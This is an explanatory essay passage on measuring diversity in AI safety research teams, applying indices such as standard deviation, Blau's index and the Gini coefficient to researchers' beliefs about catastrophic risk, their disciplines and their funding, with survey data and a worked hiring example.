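In a doctoral dissertation, Guo (2022) studied conflict within the same three kinds of subgroup, whereas the usual theories concern conflict between subgroups. Guo argued that people also compare themselves with others in their own subgroup, and that comparisons of social power can cause conflict there. Guo tested this on intact teams of full-time employees, who rated one another on several occasions. The predictions largely held for knowledge-based subgroups, but much less so for identity-based and resource-based ones. Two statisticians on the same team may thus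 be rivals, although they count only as a matching pair in Blau's index.

These results are hard to apply to the aligned team of psychologists and engineers, because the two groups differ in knowledge, opinion and money all at once. If the difference in knowledge matters most, the team should outperform one made up of eight psychologists. If the psychologists and engineers see themselves as opposing camps, an even split is the worst arrangement. A researcher can't tell which will happen from the team's composition alone, and would also have to ask members how they see the division and observe whether the two groups share information.

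## Diversifying the beliefs, disciplines or status of AI safety researchers

AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Critics of the field, and many people who work in it, think its researchers are too much alike. They all say they want more diversity, but they propose different remedies. Hiring sceptics would increase separation, hiring sociologists would increase variety, and finding new funders would reduce disparity.

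### What the calls ask for

Some calls for diversity concern beliefs. Eric Drexler complains that studies of AI safety have adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma". He means the assumption that any sufficiently capable AI system will resemble an animal, with the drives that evolution gives animals. Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity and too little independent thought among the field's mistakes. Acting on these complaints would mean recruiting people who reject what most members believe. Because the attribute is an opinion, the standard deviation (SD) or the mean Euclidean distance is the appropriate measure.

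Other calls are for a wider range of disciplines. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science* by Lazar and Nelson, judged the field's technical agenda inadequate and called for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* explains that this means studying the risks of an AI system together with the social systems it is part of. Also in 2023, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* warned the British government against relying on technical expertise alone. *The Elephant in the Room: Why AI Safety Demands Diverse Teams* (2024) suggests treating alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as a problem for social science. These are calls for variety in kinds of knowledge, which Blau's or Teachman's index can measure.

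A third group of complaints concerns money and influence. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how money from the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, strengthened the community in 2022, before the exchange went bankrupt. The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation (CV) are both suitable measures of disparity in funding.

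Some calls for a broader field are not about any of the three types of diversity. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals. That is a claim about political influence, and a large movement of very similar people might have just as much influence.

### Claims that cross from one type to another

Transformer's article on insularity makes at least three complaints, each with its own remedy. Funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings may mistake groupthink for truth, which is a reason to bring in people who disagree. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models produce their behaviour internally, tend to "rediscover" methods that language-processing researchers already have. That is a reason to hire someone who knows the older methods, whatever their views on extinction.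 The reliance on a few donors is a reason to look for others. Hiring a sceptic from the same subfield would not address the second or third complaint.

Transformer also connects insularity with a narrow range of research, in which people crowd into a few topics. Adding funders would widen that range only if the new funders chose different topics from the existing ones. This is because concentrated funding is disparity among funders, while the range of topics is variety across the field. Suppose a field has ten possible funders. If one supplies all the money and divides it equally among ten approaches, the Gini coefficient for funders is .90 and Blau's index for approaches is also .90. If all ten give the same amount to the same approach, both indices are 0. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability partly to Anthropic's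 leadership and associated grantmakers. If he is right, funders' preferences shape the field, but this is one critic's judgement.

Writers on AI more generally often argue that representative teams perform better. Werder, Cao and colleagues (2024) state that diverse teams "have been shown to improve innovation, performance, and fairness", and recommend that teams mirror the people their systems affect. This probably means matching characteristics such as gender and ethnicity, but Wallrich and colleagues found almost no average link between demographic diversity and performance. The evidence linking diversity to innovation is better for functional background, which a team can vary without mirroring the people its systems affect.

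The interviewees in *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) said diversity brought in expertise, widened perspectives and protected systems against bias. One found fairness reviews more substantive in diverse groups because members could draw on different experiences. That is a plausible account of how variety helps, but it would not justify hiring for every kind of difference. The interviews also record impressions of what helped, not a comparison of results.

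Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* addresses both the disciplines and the beliefs involved in AI safety. It proposes "safety science courts", interdisciplinary bodies that would audit models and replicate claims, and argues that policymakers should stop treating extinction as the only or most urgent concern. Interdisciplinary courts would not necessarily change that priority. A court made up of an engineer, a sociologist, a lawyer and a physician who all put extinction first would have a Blau's index of .75 for discipline but an SD of 0 for priorities.

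The most studied case is the gap between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers concentrate on present harms, such as biased decisions, and safety researchers on the dangers of more capable systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) propose conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, and tests that check a model for both security and fairness. These are proposals for more variety, but Roytburg and Miller also describe two disputes between the communities. Ethics researchers object that attention to extinction draws money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming, while safety researchers object that calls for "justice" are too vague for engineers to act on.

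A mixed team would therefore have more separation as well as more variety. The pooled studies of differences in values give some reason to expect its members to cooperate less. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. If so, the loss of cooperation might be small.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish three meanings of "bridging": linking the communities, reconciling their worldviews, and finding problems that both work on. They pursue only the last, and find shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A team can work on a shared problem without first settling its members' values, so this is closer to using variety than to reducing separation. They also think open confrontation based on careful scholarship can be useful because it exposes assumptions. Hasty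 blog posts and exchanges on social media tend to harden the division and drive newcomers away.

### Probability or log-odds

Measuring separation in beliefs about catastrophe requires a number for each person. Many people in AI safety state their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures: 0 per cent for Yann LeCun, about 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy.

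A researcher could compute the SD of these probabilities directly, or first convert each probability p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln[ p ÷ (1 − p) ]

A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 70 per cent has 0.85 and 1 per cent has −4.60. Measuring beliefs in log-odds instead of probabilities can reverse which of two teams ranks as more diverse.

| Team of eight | SD in probability | SD in log-odds |
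|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.01%, four at 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 2.31 |
| Four at 30%, four at 70% | 20 percentage points | 0.85 |

The second team has about forty times as much separation as the first when separation is measured in probability, but the first has nearly three times as much as the second when it is measured in log-odds.

The difference between two people's log-odds measures how much evidence it would take to move one of them to the other's probability. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence multiplies anyone's odds by the same factor, which is how much more likely the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. A person's odds have to rise about 101-fold to move from 0.01 to 1 per cent, but only about 5.4-fold to move from 30 to 70 per cent. Log-odds therefore suit a theory about how hard it would be for team members to persuade one another.

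Probabilities suit a theory about what members want to do, if members weigh options by expected losses. With a world population of 8 billion, the two camps in the first team expect 0.8 million and 80 million deaths, and those in the second expect 2.4 billion and 5.6 billion, a much wider gap. But the first team might disagree more over a particular decision. If members think a pause in AI development is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1 per cent, the first team splits evenly and the second is unanimous. If the threshold is 50 per cent, only the second team splits.

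Extreme answers are also a problem, because 0 and 100 per cent have no finite log-odds. Suppose a researcher enters 99 per cent for both Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, 50 per cent for Hinton and Christiano, and some small number for LeCun. The SD in log-odds is 3.4 if that number is 1 per cent, 5.0 if it is 0.01 per cent and 6.8 if it is 0.0001 per cent. The SD in probability is about 37 percentage points each time. Researchers who report separation in log-odds therefore have to say how they treated answers of zero, and ideally should report the SD in probability too.

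### What surveys show about beliefs

Questionnaires usually measure agreement with statements instead. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows results for four. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

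| Statement | Agree | SD, everyone | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

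Field concludes that experts cluster into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that certain answers are correlated. For example, people who expect AIs to remain tools without goals of their own also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work. But the same correlations would appear if experts were spread along a continuum between the two views.

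The nine statements have SDs between 1.03 and 1.32, which suggests less division than two camps at opposite ends of the scale. The maximum SD on this scale is 2, and an even spread over all five answers would give 1.41. Moderate camps at 2 and 4 remain possible, since they would give an SD of 1, and the counts for each answer would be needed to tell whether they exist.

How divided the experts look also depends on which statement they are asked about. If the same people answered both, at least 20 per cent agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are generally overstated, because the two shares, 77 and 43 per cent, add up to 120. A recruiter who used only the second statement to find "sceptics" would pick up some people who think the risks deserve attention.

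The safety researchers' averages differ sharply from everyone else's, but they come from very few people. All nine averages are multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if seven safety researchers had answered. With so few people, we can work out roughly how much they agreed. If there were seven, an average of 1.29 for the off-switch statement means their ratings added up to 9. The ratings were then either five 1s and two 2s, with an SD of 0.45, or six 1s and one 3, with an SD of 0.70. The same two SDs are possible for the statement about being concerned.

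On these two questions, the safety researchers had little separation among themselves but differed widely from the other experts. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their agreement may reflect the programme more than the field. About one in ten people who received the survey replied, and those interested in safety may have been more willing to reply.

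There is also evidence of disagreement within the field. In *Survey of AI safety*, a discussion of a survey of the field's leaders, one of the people who ran the survey reports that leaders and key thinkers have a wide range of views. A critic in the same discussion lists several distinct groups, including academic machine-learning researchers, a group around Anthropic, and campaigners for a pause. The field could look uniform and still contain this disagreement if safety researchers agree that AI could be catastrophic but disagree about what to do. A claim that the field "all thinks alike" should therefore specify the question on which researchers agree.

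Neither discussion shows how much separation there is within working teams. Field collected no personal information, so nobody can tell which respondents work together. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, gathered demographics, personality traits and views from about 125 alignment researchers, but the data are from early 2024 and are out of date because the field has changed quickly. Computing a standard deviation for each team would require asking every member of many teams the same question.

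### Disciplines, and the gap between safety and ethics

The best recent data on disciplines describe papers instead of people. Roytburg and Miller counted the safety and ethics keywords in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Blau's index for these three categories is .58, out of a maximum of .67. The literature as a whole is therefore nearly as varied as the categories allow, even though nine papers in ten are about only safety or only ethics.

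They also report that 83.1 per cent of writing collaborations link authors of the same kind. Two people drawn at random from the 1,233 purely safety and 1,003 purely ethics authors in their network would match only about half the time, so authors do tend to write with their own kind. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers count as mixed, so the two communities do not look completely separate.

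These categories describe research topics, but Lazar and Nelson, among others, call for a wider range of disciplines. A computer scientist who writes about fairness counts as an ethics author, and a philosopher who writes about deceptive AI counts as a safety author. A team of four computer scientists, two working on ethics and two on safety, would have a Blau's index of .50 for topic and 0 for discipline. To check whether the call for social scientists is being met, a researcher would need data on each author's training, perhaps from degrees or departments. Co-authorship is also an incomplete sign of shared knowledge, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, because people can learn from papers by authors they never work with.

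Another problem is that an index of variety describes a field only if the sample reflects the field's proportions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's dataset contains 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, which gives a Blau's index of .50, the maximum for two categories. But that balance results from how they chose the papers, so it doesn't measure the field's variety. They took the ethics papers from two conferences and most of the safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers.

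### Standing and money

Either index of disparity can also be applied to publications, citations and staff. Roytburg and Miller released their filtered data with the 2026 version of their paper, so others can count each author's papers. However, such data omit people with no conference papers, and many AI safety researchers publish on preprint servers or the forum LessWrong. A count of conference papers would rank someone with a large following on LessWrong below a student with one such paper, or leave them out altogether.

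Status can also be binary. According to Transformer, researchers can join the AI Alignment Forum only after earning "significant trust" from existing members. If members count as 1 and non-members as 0, the Gini coefficient equals the share of non-members, so a team in which two of eight people belong scores .75. This measure is easy to compute but doesn't distinguish founding members from recent arrivals.

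Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect safety researchers with ethics researchers, and found that 58.0 per cent of these chains pass through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people. When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the co-authorship network, in which a few people write with very many others, and only a small part comes from the gap between the fields.

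The same people connect the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their analysis, the share of collaborations between authors of the same kind rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent. A reform that made these authors less prominent might therefore lower disparity but also make it harder for knowledge to pass between the fields, unless other people connected the fields instead.

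Coefficient Giving's $205 million makes it a major funder, but a Gini coefficient can't be calculated without the amounts that the other funders gave. The coefficient also depends on whose shares are compared. If one funder provides $80 million and four others $5 million each, the Gini coefficient among funders is .60, against a maximum of .80. If ten laboratories then receive $10 million each, the coefficient among laboratories is 0. Their researchers have no reason to envy one another, but they may all hesitate to criticise the same donor. A study of silence or competition within teams would need a different figure, such as how much each member can spend.

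### One vacancy, three "diverse" hires

An invented AI safety team has seven researchers and one vacancy. The researchers rate their agreement that AI poses a catastrophic risk at 6, 6, 7, 6, 5, 6 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Five trained in machine learning, one in mathematics and one in philosophy. They have published 40, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 papers.

The average rating is 6. Two members are one point away from it, so the squared distances add up to 2 and the SD is √(2 ÷ 7) = 0.53. Blau's index is 1 − (25 + 1 + 1) ÷ 49 = .45. The average number of papers is 8.57 and its SD is 12.86, so the CV is 1.50. Three people apply:

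- a machine-learning researcher who rates the risk at 2 and has 3 papers
- a sociologist who rates it at 6 and has 3 papers
- a senior machine-learning researcher who rates it at 6 and has 40 papers.

| Team | SD of ratings | Blau's index of disciplines | CV of papers | Gini of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current seven | 0.53 | .45 | 1.50 | .567 |
| With the sceptic | 1.41 | .41 | 1.55 | .554 |
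| With the sociologist | 0.50 | .56 | 1.55 | .554 |
| With the senior researcher | 0.50 | .41 | 1.27 | .573 |

Each candidate's supporters can truthfully call theirs the diverse choice. The sceptic would nearly triple the SD of opinion but make the team less varied in discipline, because six of its eight members would then come from machine learning. The sociologist would add a discipline without dividing opinion further. The senior researcher would give the most published member a colleague of equal standing.

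A sincere dissenter may make the others examine their reasons, as in the experiments on group decisions. But the team may also have more friction and take longer to agree on its goals, and if the theory of attraction, selection and attrition is right, there is a fair chance that the lone sceptic will soon leave. The SD of 1.41 is still less than half the maximum of 3, so the team has one outsider rather than two camps.

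A sociologist who joins an AI safety team should bring facts and methods that nobody else on it has. The team will have to spend time learning to understand them, and may never hear about them if the sociologist stays quiet in front of a colleague with 40 papers. Studies of functional background give this kind of hire the best support, although the correlations are small and come from other kinds of team.

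Junior members may speak more freely if the team hires a second senior researcher, because no single person would dominate. But the two seniors may compete for the lead, and six juniors would then work under both of them. The indices of disparity also move in opposite directions after this hire. The CV falls, because the leading member is no longer so far above the average. The Gini coefficient rises slightly, from .567 to .573, because two people now have 80 of the team's 100 papers. Hiring a mid-career researcher with 12 papers instead would lower both, the CV to 1.34 and the Gini coefficient to .552. The manager could also share decisions and budgets more evenly without trying to even out publications, and this might do more to make the juniors willing to speak.

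Adding one person to the team could move all three indices in the direction their supporters want. A mid-career sociologist with 12 papers who rated the risk at 2 would raise the SD to 1.41 and Blau's index to .56, and lower the CV to 1.34. But the newcomer would differ from the majority in both discipline and opinion. Colleagues might attribute any objection the newcomer raised to a sociologist's training, and if the team then did better or worse, nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

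### What a sceptic knows

The sceptic may bring knowledge as well as an opinion, since people who rate a risk at 2 usually have a reason. The machine-learning sceptic may have spent years watching systems fail in ways that make an AI takeover seem remote, and the rest of the team may never have seen those failures. Drexler, for example, points in his complaint to the absence of evolutionary pressure on AI systems, which a team could examine whether or not it shared his conclusion.

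Field found that experts' opinions were related to their knowledge. The respondents who were least concerned about catastrophe knew least about AI safety concepts, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning concepts. For example, 41 per cent of those who were less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, against 15 per cent of those who knew it well or fairly well. A sceptic could thus teach a safety team something about engineering and learn something about safety. But a candidate's opinion is a poor guide to what they know. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as survival, and the correlation between knowing about it and thinking the risks overstated was only −.23.

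A team that wants a sceptic's knowledge should record it as knowledge. Suppose all five machine-learning members work on language models and the sceptic works on robots. If that difference matters for the team's task, robotics can count as a separate category, and the sceptic then raises Blau's index to .56, as the sociologist does. The manager should draw the categories before seeing the candidates, because one can always find a label that nobody else on the team has.

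If members disagree because they know different facts, their ratings should move closer once they share those facts. If the ratings stay apart, the difference probably lies in values, starting assumptions or how much weight each person gives to arguments about systems that do not yet exist. In Field's survey, experts read a short text, usually a warning about dangerous technology, and then rated the nine statements again. Their answers barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not suggest that one missing fact explains most of the disagreement.

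The argument applies to the sociologist too. She agrees with the team that AI poses a catastrophic risk, but if she comes from the AI ethics tradition, she might rate "extinction should be our first priority" at 2. The SD for that statement would then rise while the SD for the original statement fell. Hiring someone from another discipline may therefore still lead to conflict, and hiring a sceptic may not bring new information.

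### Hiring for fairness or legitimacy

A manager may have good reasons unrelated to performance for changing a team's make-up. A field with well-paid and influential jobs should arguably be open to everyone who could do them. People affected by AI systems may also have a claim to a say in how researchers judge those systems, even if their involvement doesn't improve the judgements. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* notes that affected people have demanded a role in AI evaluation, but its own case rests on the expertise that people gain from lived experience, which it gives guidance on using.

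Fairness arguments for diversity do not depend on a positive correlation between diversity and performance, so the small correlations that meta-analyses report do not weaken them. They become vulnerable when their supporters also claim that diversity improves performance. If a laboratory justifies fair hiring by promising more innovation, and innovation does not increase, critics will say that the case for fairness has failed too.

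Fairness also needs its own measurements. Freire, Porcaro and Gómez (2020), in *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, were concerned about historical biases and imbalances of power in AI, and tracked them with indices based on the formulas ecologists use for species. For gender they used Teachman's index divided by its maximum, which measures how even the mix is. At the RecSys conference on recommender systems, all the keynote speakers were men in 2017 and all were women in 2019, so both years score 0. This is correct for variety, but in a field where men write most of the papers, the two years are not equally unfair to women. A measure of representation has to compare the speakers with a reference group, such as everyone who works in the field, to show which group is underrepresented.

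Freire and colleagues then averaged their scores for gender, for country and for the mix of universities, companies and research centres. For NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, the average was .59 in 2018 and .60 in 2019, although the gender score rose from .70 to .89 and the country score fell from .36 to .19. Someone concerned about women's or poorer countries' access to the field would need to see the separate scores.

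Adding someone to a team also does not necessarily give them power. Suppose seven researchers can each spend $10,000 without approval, and the team adds a representative of the people its systems affect, who has no budget. The team gains a kind of experience it lacked, but the Gini coefficient for budgets rises from 0 to .125. If the aim was to give affected people influence, the representative also needs a budget or a vote.
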